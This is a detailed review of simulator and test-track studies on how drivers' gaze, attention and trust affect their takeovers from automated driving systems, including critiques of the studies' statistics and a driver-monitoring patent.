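Each driver first had two easy takeovers with 12 seconds to respond. The third came after about 26 minutes. The SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle at the last moment, the request sounded, and the car began to brake gently. Drivers had 4.9, 5.7 or 6.6 seconds until impact, depending on how closely they had been following. A line of traffic filled the left lane, so only harder braking could prevent a crash.

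Coders had labelled every video frame from the minute before the request. The researchers measured how often each driver glanced at the centre screen and the longest time the driver's eyes were off the road. They then used k-means clustering, which groups similar cases, to sort the drivers into three groups, which they labelled high, medium and low risk.

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
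| Drivers | 20 | 36 | 33 |
| Glances at the road in the minute | 1.1 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| Share of the minute spent looking at the road | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Longest time with eyes off the road | 44 s | 21 s | 9 s |
| Time from request to braking | 2.31 s | 1.86 s | 1.63 s |

Drivers who had hardly looked up braked 0.68 seconds later than those who had looked up often, and travelled about 19 metres further in that time. The groups did not differ reliably in when they first looked at the road (0.69 seconds on average) or first touched the wheel (1.14 seconds), so the delay seems to come from understanding and deciding, as the overlapping-steps model predicts. Zeeb and colleagues conclude that thinking, rather than movement, determines takeover time. This need not conflict with the large handheld effect in Zhang's data, because Zeeb's drivers used a rotary knob and had nothing to put down.

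Crashes followed the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Of the high-risk drivers, 45% crashed, compared with 15% of the low-risk drivers, but the test across all three groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Because the researchers designed the emergency so that some people would crash, these rates don't measure how often drivers would crash on a road.

Gaze was useful for predicting the braking times of groups but only roughly predicted those of individual drivers. The reported statistics imply that group membership explained about 16% of the variation in braking time. If the times are roughly normal, a random driver from the high-risk group would still brake sooner than a random driver from the low-risk group about one time in five.

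Zeeb and colleagues formed their groups from gaze alone, without using the braking times, so they did not tune the groups to produce the result. But they did not test the grouping on new drivers, so the experiment does not show whether the same boundaries would identify slow responders among other people, or with another task or hazard.

### Looking away at the request and looking away by habit

"Gaze predicts takeover time" can mean that drivers respond later if their eyes are off the road when the takeover request comes, or that they respond later if they have seldom checked the road, wherever they are looking at that moment. Either could be true without the other. A driver who looks up every few seconds may be reading when the request sounds and still know that the left lane is full, while one who has ignored the road for ten minutes may have looked up just before the request and not yet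 made sense of the scene.

Zeeb and colleagues grouped drivers in the Daimler experiment by their gaze habits over a minute, but 27 of the 89 drivers were already looking at the road when the takeover request came. The researchers excluded these drivers when they timed the first look but included them when they compared braking times. Drivers who check the road often are more likely to be looking at it when a request comes, so part of their advantage may come from where they were looking at that moment. The researchers did not compare the 27 with the others.

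The number is also surprisingly high. Based on the share of the minute each group spent looking at the road, only about 6 drivers would be looking at it at any given moment by chance. Something probably drew the others' attention, perhaps the SUV changing lanes or the traffic passing on the left.

Monitoring habits were only moderately stable. Zeeb and colleagues grouped drivers again using their gaze before the first two takeovers, at 11 and 19 minutes. From 11 to 19 minutes, 59% of drivers stayed in the same group, and from 19 to 26 minutes, 67% did. Given the group sizes, about 37% would have stayed by chance. Drivers seem to have a personal style of checking the road, and it settled during the drive, but nobody measured whether it lasts until the next day.

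Even a stable habit might not cause the delay. The groups were similar in age, sex, annual mileage and experience with driver assistance, but the researchers did not measure personality or driving style. Cautious people may both check the road more and brake sooner. If so, making an incautious driver look up every 10 seconds would help less than the table suggests. A better experiment would issue takeover requests at random moments, record both the driver's gaze at that moment and their monitoring over the previous minutes, and compare several takeovers by the same person.

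Whether momentary gaze or gaze habits matter most affects what an in-car camera should measure. If momentary gaze matters most, the car could wait, when it has time, for the driver to look up before handing over control. If habits matter most, the car would need a record of the driver's gaze over the last minute or more, and should give a driver who has hardly looked up a longer time budget.

### Machine learning with eye data

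Most models of takeover time contain no gaze data. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) trained XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees, on 519 of Zhang's mean takeover times. The inputs included whether the driver had a visual task but not where the driver looked, and the model predicts group averages. The paper also describes an earlier model by Gold and others, which used the time budget, traffic, practice, lane and age. Its predictions were within 0.1 to 0.7 seconds on data from five further studies. Eye data would have to improve on that accuracy to be worth collecting.

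Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, tried to predict takeover time from drivers' gaze in the 5 seconds before the takeover request. (SA is situation awareness, a driver's grasp of what is happening around the car.) In a Beijing simulator, 42 people rode in a Level 3 car at 100 km/h while they watched videos or read news and sent messages. The car issued the request 5 seconds before either a motorway exit or a point on the main road where nothing happened, and drivers responded by pressing a button.

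The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to measure average pupil size, the average length of a fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot) and the average length of a saccade (a jump between spots). They combined these into one score and gave it to seven tree-based models, together with the driver's age, sex and driving experience, the type of task and the takeover scenario. The models assigned each takeover to a reaction-time class, but the paper does not define the classes.

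Wan and colleagues excluded 60 of the 168 trials, mostly because of poor eye recordings, which left 108 trials from 27 of the 42 drivers. They trained the models on a random 80% of these trials and tested them on the other 20%.

| Model | Accuracy on test trials |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 82% |
| CatBoost | 73% |
| Random forest, AdaBoost, GBDT, XGBoost | 64% each |
| Extra trees | 55% |

A fifth of 108 trials is about 22, so LightGBM got 18 right and the runner-up 16. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for LightGBM's accuracy runs from roughly 61% to 93%. The classes are undefined, so the accuracy of always guessing the most common class can't be calculated.

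The researchers split the data by trial, and each driver contributed four trials, so nearly every driver in the test set also appeared in the training set. The models also used each driver's age, sex and experience, which together nearly identify a person among 27. A model could partly learn that a particular 52-year-old presses the button slowly, which would not help predict a new driver's takeover time. The usual remedy is to train on all drivers but one, test on that driver, and repeat for each driver.

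Wan and colleagues report that the eye score contributed 29% to LightGBM's predictions, more than any other input. However, none of the score's three measures records where the driver was looking, which is the information that matters most here. Pupil size also changes with light, including light from a screen.

The published durations also look reversed. They are 0.07 to 0.18 seconds for fixations and 0.14 to 0.43 for saccades, but fixations normally last a few tenths of a second and saccades less than a tenth. The researchers may have swapped the labels or defined the terms differently. If they swapped the labels, the score treats a long fixation as a sign of good awareness when they meant the opposite.

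The type of task changed all three eye measures but not the reaction time, which suggests that a change in eye measures does not always mean a change in readiness. Wan and colleagues describe their result as a predictive association, not a causal one.

Larger models that use more sensors reportedly get better results. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a neural network called DeepTake is 83% to 96% accurate at classifying whether, when and how well drivers take over. The same paper reports that such models struggle with conditions missing from their training data and may fail when a driver responds unusually. This is a serious weakness because the slowest takeovers are unusual responses.

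*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports on 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, each with a 7-second time budget. Drivers' own ratings of the takeover predicted takeover time more strongly than the gaze measures did. A car could not use those ratings, because drivers gave them after each takeover. Drivers may also have rated themselves more alert because they had just responded quickly. The gaze measures covered both the 30 seconds before the takeover and the takeover itself, so the experiment does not isolate what gaze before the takeover predicts.

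### Quick takeovers that go wrong

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first control action, whether or not that action is sensible. In the Daimler emergency, only two of the drivers who crashed hit the broken-down vehicle. The rest hit traffic in the left lane, presumably because they moved over without checking that lane. A fast swerve would still have given them a good takeover time. Zhang and colleagues note the same problem in several studies, where drivers with short time budgets or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered severely.

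Zeeb and colleagues tested takeover quality directly in a second simulator experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016). During automated driving, 11 of the 79 participants had no task, while others wrote an email, read the news or watched a video. In one takeover, the lane markings faded in a bend and a side wind pushed the car for 10 seconds. The groups did not differ reliably in how soon they touched the wheel or how soon the automation went off. But drivers who had been reading or watching a video strayed an average of 28 to 29 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 20 for drivers without a task.

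Drivers also judged the tasks' effects poorly. They rated the email task the most distracting and the video the least, yet the email writers did no worse than drivers without a task. With about 11 people in the comparison group, the experiment could detect only large differences, so the email task may still have had a smaller effect.

The same experiment shows a benefit of watching the road that takeover time cannot measure. In its last takeover, the car slowed for a lower speed limit about a kilometre before its lane ended. Of the drivers without a task, 36% took over before the car asked them to, compared with 11% of those writing an email, 5% of those watching a video and none of those reading. Takeover times for these early takeovers would have been negative, so the researchers measured the distance to the end of the lane instead. Drivers without a task took control an average of 414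 metres before the lane ended, while the other groups averaged 154 to 177 metres.

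## Simulated failures and hazards without a warning

In Zeeb's second experiment, some drivers who were watching the road took over before the takeover request. A Level 2 driver may have to take over unprompted every time, because the car can fail without a warning. A takeover request gives even a driver who is reading a phone a reason to look up. In a silent failure, drivers have to see for themselves that something is wrong, and they also have to see the traffic around them to choose a response.

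There may be little time to do either. If the lane centring stops working while the car points one degree off the direction of the lane, at 110 km/h the car moves sideways by about half a metre every second. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 1.6 seconds. A driver who had just begun a 2-second look at the centre screen would still be looking at it.

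### Taking the road out of view

Researchers at the University of Leeds have run several simulator experiments on this problem. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* (2017), Louw, Madigan and colleagues tested 75 drivers, in five groups of 15, using a Jaguar cab inside a moving dome. A simulated Level 2 system drove each person along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). For about 100 seconds at a time, the researchers changed what the drivers could see or gave them something else to do.

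The view then cleared, a tone sounded, and a symbol on the dashboard flashed yellow to show that the automation was "uncertain". Drivers had to judge for themselves whether to step in. Three seconds later, the car ahead sped up, changed lane or braked. It braked in the second and sixth of the six events, slowing at 5 m/s², which left 3 seconds until a collision. The automation did not brake, so a driver who did nothing crashed.

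| Group (15 drivers each) | View and task beforehand | Crashes, first braking event | Crashes, second braking event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | Clear view | 5 | 0 |
| Light fog | Nearby traffic only | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy fog | No view of the road | 7 | 3 |
| Heavy fog and quiz | Quiz questions in place of the road | 2 | 0 |
| No fog and number task | Clear view, repeating digits aloud | 4 | 0 |
| All 75 drivers | | 19 | 4 |

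The differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance in both events (p = 0.073 and 0.064). Unexpectedly, drivers who could see the road throughout crashed more often than those answering a quiz with no view of it, possibly because the quiz appeared on the road scene itself and kept their eyes pointing ahead. A driver using a phone in the lap looks down, so the low number of crashes in the quiz group is weak evidence about phone use.

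### How drivers who crashed looked at the road

Louw and colleagues calculated PRC for each second after the view cleared, to compare drivers who crashed in the first braking event with those who did not. They used the narrow version, which counts only fixations within a 6-degree circle.

Average PRC over the 6 seconds did not differ significantly between drivers who crashed and those who didn't (p = 0.53), but the second-by-second pattern did. Drivers who crashed directed about 51% of their fixations at the road centre in the first two seconds, while the others directed 70.5% there in the first second and 84% in the second. In the third second, just before the car ahead braked, the share was 97% for drivers who crashed and 71% for the others.

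Louw and colleagues describe the first pattern as erratic and suggest that the drivers either were surprised or trusted the car to deal with the hazard. The low early values are the better supported result. The researchers made six comparisons, one for each second, and only the difference in second 2 would survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons. PRC also does not show where else these drivers were looking. Some may have been looking at the yellow symbol, which would match the glances at the instrument cluster after real takeover requests.

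The researchers recommend that cars direct drivers' attention to a hazard at least 6 seconds before a collision. Drivers in their experiment had 6 seconds, 3 from the alert to the braking and 3 from the braking to impact, and a quarter of them still crashed the first time. The researchers tested no other warning time, so the experiment does not show that 6 seconds is enough.

### Removing the alert

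These failures were not fully silent, because of the yellow symbol and the tone. In a later simulator experiment, *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation failures*, Louw, Kuo, Romano and colleagues (2019) made the automation fail with no takeover warning. They gave drivers a visual non-driving task and a task that required them to keep watching the road. Non-driving tasks affected both how drivers responded and where they looked after the failure.

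Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that when automated steering failed silently, the severity of the failure and drivers' mental load affected how soon drivers responded, how much their responses varied and how they corrected the steering. A single takeover time for silent failures would therefore be misleading, since drivers have less to notice when the car drifts slowly than when it swerves.

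Automation can also fail to detect a hazard without malfunctioning. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph (48 km/h), twice manually and twice with a hands-off Level 2 system. The researchers told them that the system could not detect hazards and that they had to watch the road at all times. Each drive included three hazards that would have caused a crash unless the driver responded, and three that looked the same at first but never became dangerous. Drivers received no alert for any of them.

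Drivers first looked at the hazards at about the same time in both modes but acted later with Level 2 on. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering action, measured from when the hazard became real, for example when a pedestrian started to cross.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
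| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 metres during these delays. Drivers using Level 2 also had a shorter time to collision when they acted. For the pedestrian from the right after dark, the researchers' model estimates 3.1 seconds with Level 2 and 3.8 seconds in manual driving.

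The difference was larger for pedestrians who stopped at the kerb. According to the same model, a typical manual driver braked or steered for the pedestrian on the right 42% of the time after dark, compared with 5% for a typical Level 2 driver. Unlike manual drivers, Level 2 drivers mostly waited to see what the pedestrian would do instead of acting as a precaution.

Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond despite what they had been told. They also suggest that hands-off drivers need extra time to reach the wheel, and cite an experiment by Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) in which drivers reacted to silent failures sooner with their hands on the wheel than off it.

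The researchers counted a steering movement of more than 2 degrees as an action, but manual drivers may steer that much simply to stay in lane, which would make some of their responses look earlier than they were. The estimates of when drivers first looked are also imprecise. For the pedestrian crossing from the left, they are compatible with a difference of about half a second in either direction. Looking later could therefore still explain part of the delay in acting, but probably not all of it, because that delay was almost a second.

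The comparison between day and night is separate evidence that drivers who look at a hazard sooner do not always respond sooner. Drivers noticed the pedestrian crossing from the left about half a second earlier in daylight than after dark, but they did not brake or steer any earlier.

### Eyes on the road, mind on something else

A driver can also watch the road while thinking about a phone call. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, tested whether this slows the response. They analysed data from 37 people using a hands-off Level 2 system on a simulated motorway. In one of two drives, participants heard a series of digits and had to say aloud the one from two steps earlier, which loads memory but leaves the eyes free.

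The car followed 25 metres behind another. In the critical events, the car ahead braked and a takeover request sounded at the same moment, so these were not silent failures. If both cars start at the same speed and the one ahead slows at a rate a, the gap d closes after √(2d/a) seconds. Braking at 5.55 m/s² therefore gave a time budget of 3 seconds, and braking at 2 m/s² gave 5 seconds.

Drivers braked 1.16 seconds after the takeover request with the short time budget and 1.28 seconds after it with the long one. In the 30 seconds after takeover, they also wandered more within the lane with the short budget, with a standard deviation of 36 centimetres compared with 25. The memory task had no reliable effect on how soon drivers braked or put their hands on the wheel, but it greatly narrowed their gaze. Horizontal gaze dispersion (the standard deviation of gaze angle) fell from 10.0 to 5.4 degrees,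 and drivers looked less at their mirrors.

The hazard always appeared directly ahead, where drivers under mental load were already looking, so their narrow gaze did little harm here. It could do much more harm if the danger came from the next lane. Goodridge and colleagues offer a related explanation, that braking for a car growing larger in view is so well practised that it needs little thought, while deciding whether to change lanes does need thought. This may also explain why mental load did affect responses to the silent steering failures that Mole and colleagues studied.

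Another weakness of the null result is that the analysis includes only 241 of the 296 critical events the 37 drivers faced. The researchers removed collisions, along with cases in which drivers already had their hands on the wheel or had implausible reaction times. If mental load caused some of the collisions, the braking times would not reflect that.

### Changes in gaze that stays on the road

Automation on its own seems to widen drivers' gaze, whereas mental load narrows it. Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, analysed the four groups from the fog experiment that did not do the number task. In stretches when every driver had a clear view, horizontal gaze dispersion was 8.35 degrees with automation and 6.92 degrees in manual driving.

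Wider gaze could mean that drivers were checking the traffic more or just looking at the scenery more. After the screens cleared and the alert sounded, gaze dispersion no longer differed between automated and manual driving or between the groups, so 100 seconds without a view had no lasting effect on this measure.

Louw and Merat also point out that the two groups with the most dispersed gaze, those with no fog and heavy fog, had the most collisions. In the first braking event, 12 of the 30 drivers in these groups crashed, compared with 3 of 30 in the other two groups. Louw and Merat conclude that keeping drivers' gaze near the road centre helps them take in the situation. With only four groups, though, any other difference between the conditions could explain the difference in collisions.

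Drivers may also need to look widely once a hazard appears. In the 3 seconds after the car ahead first braked, drivers using automation had a horizontal gaze dispersion of 4.0 degrees. The second time it braked, their dispersion was 6.8 degrees, and far fewer crashed. Louw and Merat think the drivers had learned to check the next lane for a way out. The best pattern may therefore be to look ahead early enough to see the hazard and then look around for an escape. An average over a whole drive would not show this pattern.

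Drivers can look at the road without noticing what is on it. In *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021), IIHS and the research company Westat tested this on a motorway in Maryland. Thirty-one people drove a 2019 Mercedes-Benz C300, which has a Level 2 system, for about an hour. Three times, a car with a large pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket strapped to its back overtook them and stayed in view for about 30 seconds. Afterwards, the researchers asked the drivers whether they had seen anything odd and, if they remembered the bear, how many times it had appeared.

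Eight of the 31 drivers did not remember the bear, 16 remembered it but not how many times it appeared, and 7 got both right. Almost all of the 11 drivers who regularly used Level 2 in their own cars, and had it on in the test, remembered the bear. Among the 20 drivers new to Level 2, those who drove with the system on did worse than those who drove with it off. Mueller and colleagues suggest that supervising an unfamiliar system takes up attention that experienced users can give to the road.

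No experienced users drove with the system off, so the study can't show whether Level 2 helps them. Those users may have been more observant drivers to begin with. The groups were also too small for proper statistical tests, and the researchers dropped five people who kept switching off the system when they were supposed to use it. These people may have been the ones who trusted it least.

The gaze data are more useful than the group results because they show how little the usual measure of looking away captures. The first row of the table is the total time spent looking at the instrument cluster, the centre screen and everything else inside the car. The other rows divide up the remaining time, except for glances at the rearview mirror.

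| Share of time in ordinary stretches of the drive | Did not remember the bear | Remembered the bear and the count |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 17% | 18% |
| Straight ahead | 77% | 71% |
| Sides of the road and side mirrors | 3.5% | 6.2% |

On ordinary stretches of the drive, drivers who missed a giant pink bear looked at the road as much as those who counted it correctly, but kept their eyes more on its middle. The difference was larger while the bear was in view, but that comparison is partly circular, since anyone who noticed the bear would look towards it. The ordinary stretches avoid this problem, but only 7 drivers got everything right, and a narrow gaze can come from mental load or from daydreaming.

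How far ahead drivers look also changes. In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of no longer steering. They had 12 people steer round a simulated oval track and later played back each person's own steering as if the car were driving itself, so that the view was identical. They also played everyone the same standard recording.

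When steering, people looked on average at a point they would reach in 2.0 seconds. They looked 2.17 seconds ahead during playback of their own steering and 2.22 seconds ahead during the standard recording. At the track speed of 8 metres per second, the extra 0.2 seconds is 1.6 metres. In all three conditions, the eyes jumped to a point on the road, followed it for about a third of a second, and jumped to the next. Mole and colleagues suggest that people look further ahead when they aren't steering because they can no longer predict the car's path from their own steering.

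The track had no traffic, buildings or other distractions, and participants kept their hands on the wheel. The experiment therefore shows where drivers look when they only supervise the car. The researchers propose using this gaze pattern as a baseline, so a large departure from it would suggest that the driver is no longer monitoring the car. Since gaze changed so little when people merely stopped steering, the wider gaze in the fog experiment may be due more to having traffic and scenery to look at than to not steering.

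### What simulators leave out

Participants know that a simulator crash can't hurt them. This could make them slower to act than they would be on a road, but knowing that researchers are watching could also make them more attentive. The researchers also decide when drivers lose sight of the road, whereas a driver with a phone chooses when to look away and may become absorbed in the phone. Louw and Merat think their experiment probably understates the effects of automation for this reason.

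The drives are also short. Louw and colleagues acknowledge that 20 minutes may be too little for drivers to become properly disengaged. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenlee and others in which people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Over 40 minutes, their ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined more with Level 2 automation than in manual driving. Even 40 minutes is far shorter than the weeks and months over which owners learn to trust a system.

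The most important difference may be how often things go wrong. Lee's drivers met 24 events in about 36 minutes, and 12 of them required action. The rate in Virginia Tech's study for NHTSA works out to roughly one crash or near-crash per 50 hours of driving at 60 mph. Someone who expects trouble every minute or so will watch the road more closely than a commuter who has had none for months. In the fog experiment, 19 drivers crashed the first time the car ahead braked and 4 the second time, which suggests how much expectation matters. An owner's first silent failure would also come without the tone.

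## Crashes on a Volvo test track with eyes on the road

On a test track, drivers feel a real car steer and brake, and researchers can put the same hazard in front of each of them. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, did this with 106 Volvo Cars employees at AstaZero, a track near Gothenburg. They wanted to know what would keep drivers watching the road, and whether drivers who did watch would step in when the automation missed something.

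### The object behind the lead car

Participants sat in a model-year 2016 Volvo XC90 with test software that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The researchers told everyone to supervise the car throughout, so their role was Level 2. The XC90 followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with no other traffic. After 30 minutes the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag.

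In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos to time each step. The object first came into view over a crest, about 11 seconds (206 metres) before the car would reach it. The lead car blocked the view again with about 8 seconds left and began to swerve at about 3.5 seconds. The object was in full view at about 2.5 seconds. An attentive driver could therefore glimpse the object early, but had little time left when it reappeared.

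Coders labelled each glance as on or off the path ahead, and counted closed eyes as an off-road glance.

### Supervising without reminders

In Experiment 1, the researchers told 30 people that they would ride in a "self-driving car" designed to handle the whole route. They asked the participants to supervise it, banned phones, and told them to keep their hands off the wheel. The car gave no reminders to pay attention. It braked by itself 2 seconds before reaching the balloon car, so nobody could crash.

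All 30 participants looked away for more than 2 seconds at least once. Eleven had a glance longer than 8 seconds, and three had one longer than 18. The longest lasted 39.6 seconds, during which the car travelled up to 770 metres while the driver looked at the centre of the steering wheel. One participant was asleep when the hazard appeared. Average percent road centre (PRC) was still 79%, about the same as in manual driving, so these lapses were not visible in the average.

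Six of the 30 participants steered away from the balloon car, but only one did so before their own car began to brake. Ten more said they had felt an impulse to act. Participants rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at about 6 on a 1-to-7 scale, which is unsurprising given what the researchers had told them.

### Reminders, training and 21 crashes

Experiment 2 changed the instructions and the car. Sixteen new participants read a two-page manual that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility for safety. The car now displayed a reminder if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a time, or for most of a 12-second period. After 7 seconds it showed a red icon and slowed gently. A person in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered these reminders according to fixed rules.

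The reminders and the manual together mostly broke long off-road glances into shorter ones. Nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds, and the median share of off-road glances over 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. But drivers looked away more often, 664 times an hour compared with 566, and average PRC rose only from 78.8% to 81.6%. Dividing the off-road time by the number of glances gives an average glance of about 1.0 second, down from about 1.35.

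After 15 minutes the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers (38%) did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. After 30 minutes the drivers came upon the garbage bag. This time the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and five drivers (31%) hit the bag. The drift evidently did not put every driver on guard, and it may even have reassured some, since the car corrected itself.

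For Experiment 3, 60 people had half an hour of training, most of them in a classroom between a day and two weeks beforehand. They watched a video about an obstacle that the car would not detect, and learned that they would have to brake or steer around it themselves. All got attention reminders. Half also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds.

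| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Manual | Attention | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Training | Attention | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Attention | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Attention and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Attention and hands | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |
| Total | | | | 21 of 76 |

Any contact with the object counted as a crash. The overall crash rate was 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%, and it did not differ reliably between conditions. The drivers were watching the road closely, with an average PRC of 93% between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, compared with 76% in Experiment 1.

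Many drivers still crashed after reminders had improved their gaze. The experiments can't show whether the reminders prevented any crashes, because the car in Experiment 1 braked for every driver. Without reminders, more than 28% might have crashed.

### How well a glance away predicted a crash

Victor and colleagues reported how many drivers in Experiment 3 looked away during each of the last three 5-second periods. In the final one, 38% of the 16 drivers who crashed had an off-road glance, compared with 7% of the 44 who did not. That is 6 drivers and 3 drivers. The same arithmetic for the other periods gives this table:

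| Time before reaching the object | Crashes among drivers who looked away | Crashes among drivers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 s | 8 of 19 (42%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| 10 to 5 s | 9 of 17 (53%) | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| Last 5 s | 6 of 9 (67%) | 10 of 51 (20%) |

Drivers who looked away in the last 5 seconds were more than three times as likely to crash, a difference that would seldom arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.008). So gaze did help predict who would crash.

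It is much less useful for identifying who will crash. A car that flagged every driver who looked away in those last 5 seconds would be right about 6 of the 9 people it flagged, but it would miss 10 of the 16 crashes. Its predictions would be correct for 47 of the 60 drivers (78%), compared with 44 (73%) if it predicted that nobody would crash. Most of the crashes came from drivers who had kept their eyes on the road, because a 20% risk among 51 people produces more crashes than a 67% risk among 9.

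These figures cover the last 5 seconds, which mostly explains why they seem to conflict with the statement by Victor and colleagues that drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. For part of that time the lead car still hid the object, so a driver could look away and be back in time to see it. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. So at least five of the six who looked away and crashed had looked back by then, with about 39 metres to go.

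Those glances could still have mattered, because a driver who looked back at the road 2 seconds before impact may have missed the lead car's swerve and would have had less time to work out what was happening. A badly timed glance may be part of the explanation for up to 6 of the 16 crashes in Experiment 3, but a glance in those last seconds does not explain the other 10.

"Eyes on the object" also slightly overstates what the coders could see, since they recorded whether drivers were looking ahead through the windscreen, not exactly what they were looking at. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the lead car swerved, and another was unsure, although all of them had been facing the road when it first came into view. Some may have looked at the object without taking it in, like the drivers in Maryland who missed the pink bear. That could explain why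 they made no use of the early glimpse, but it is a poor explanation for what they did in the last 2 seconds, when a balloon car filled the lane.

### Seeing the hazard and waiting for the car

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues grouped the 76 drivers by these ratings. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in the middle crashed.

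Interviews are consistent with this. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but said, "I did not because I thought the car would steer away from the bag." In Experiment 3, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of all the drivers who crashed had expected the car to do something, although the researchers had told them that it might not.

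In the videos, drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7 to 8 seconds before reaching the object, so many of them had reacted to the early glimpse. But the high-trust drivers started to steer later, at a median of 1.10 seconds before the object, compared with 1.91 seconds for the low-trust drivers. The 0.8-second difference is about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Roughly half of the drivers who crashed never steered, a third never touched the wheel during the conflict, and none braked.

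Waiting for the car to act leaves the driver less time to steer, because the driver can tell that it won't act only once it has failed to do so when expected. Suppose a driver expects the car to brake 2 seconds before the object, as it did in Experiment 1. At 1.5 seconds the driver notices that nothing has happened and needs another 0.7 seconds to start steering, which leaves 0.8 seconds, or 16 metres, before the object. A driver who expected no help would have started steering when the lead car swerved.

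Pipkorn and colleagues describe this in terms of looming, the growth of an object's image as the car approaches it. Drivers who expect the car to brake tolerate more looming before they act, because they predicted some of it. This can't be the full explanation, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.028).

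The trust ratings have a serious weakness, which Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge: drivers gave them after they had either crashed or escaped. Drivers who had just sat still and hit a balloon car had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the system, and those who had grabbed the wheel had an obvious reason to report doubts. The perfect split between 21 and 0 therefore probably overstates how sharply their trust differed beforehand. The late steering is stronger evidence because it does not depend on memory.

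### Hands on the wheel

Holding the wheel did not help drivers avoid crashing in Experiment 3. Of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. Seven of those 9 had their hands on the wheel in the seconds before the crash. The two groups steered a median of 1.3 and 1.6 seconds before reaching the object, which is not a reliable difference (p = 0.53).

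With 30 people in each group, the crash rates are compatible with the requirement having any effect from a benefit of 16 percentage points to a harm of 29. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it would have detected one large enough to solve the problem.

Pipkorn and colleagues limit the finding to this kind of hazard, an object straight ahead. If the car suddenly steered the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel might resist the movement by reflex. Holding the wheel also makes it harder to hold a phone. Their participants only had to rest their hands on the wheel, and a rule that made drivers do some of the steering might work differently.

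### Three warning signs during the drive

Between 13.5 and 12 seconds before the object came into view, about 70% of the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road at any moment, compared with about 86% of the others. That suggests a difference in habits, so a car might be able to detect drivers at risk long before any hazard.

Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, looked for such habits over the whole drive in 54 of the participants. They found three patterns associated with crashing: little visual attention to the road ahead, highly concentrated gaze (a very high PRC), and slow responses to attention reminders. An algorithm combining all three very accurately classified which drivers crashed, and a car with an eye tracker could run it in real time.

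A patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), gives example rules for the same three signs. Its published success rates exactly fit a group of 54 drivers, 21 of whom crashed, so it very probably describes the same data. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Warning sign | Example rule | Flagged, of 21 who crashed | Flagged, of 33 who did not |
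|---|---|---|---|
| Little attention to the road | Eyes ahead for under 30% of a 4-second window, more than 3% of the time | 12 | 3 |
| Slow response | Average response to reminders over 0.9 s | 7 | 0 |
| Concentrated gaze | Eyes ahead for over 92% of a 60-second window, more than 38% of the time | 5 | 1 |
| Any of the three | | 20 | 4 |

The application reports a "specificity" of 0.967 for the combined rule, but this is the share of drivers predicted to be safe who were safe (29 of 30). Specificity normally means the share of safe drivers whom the rule predicts to be safe, which is 29 of 33, or 88%.

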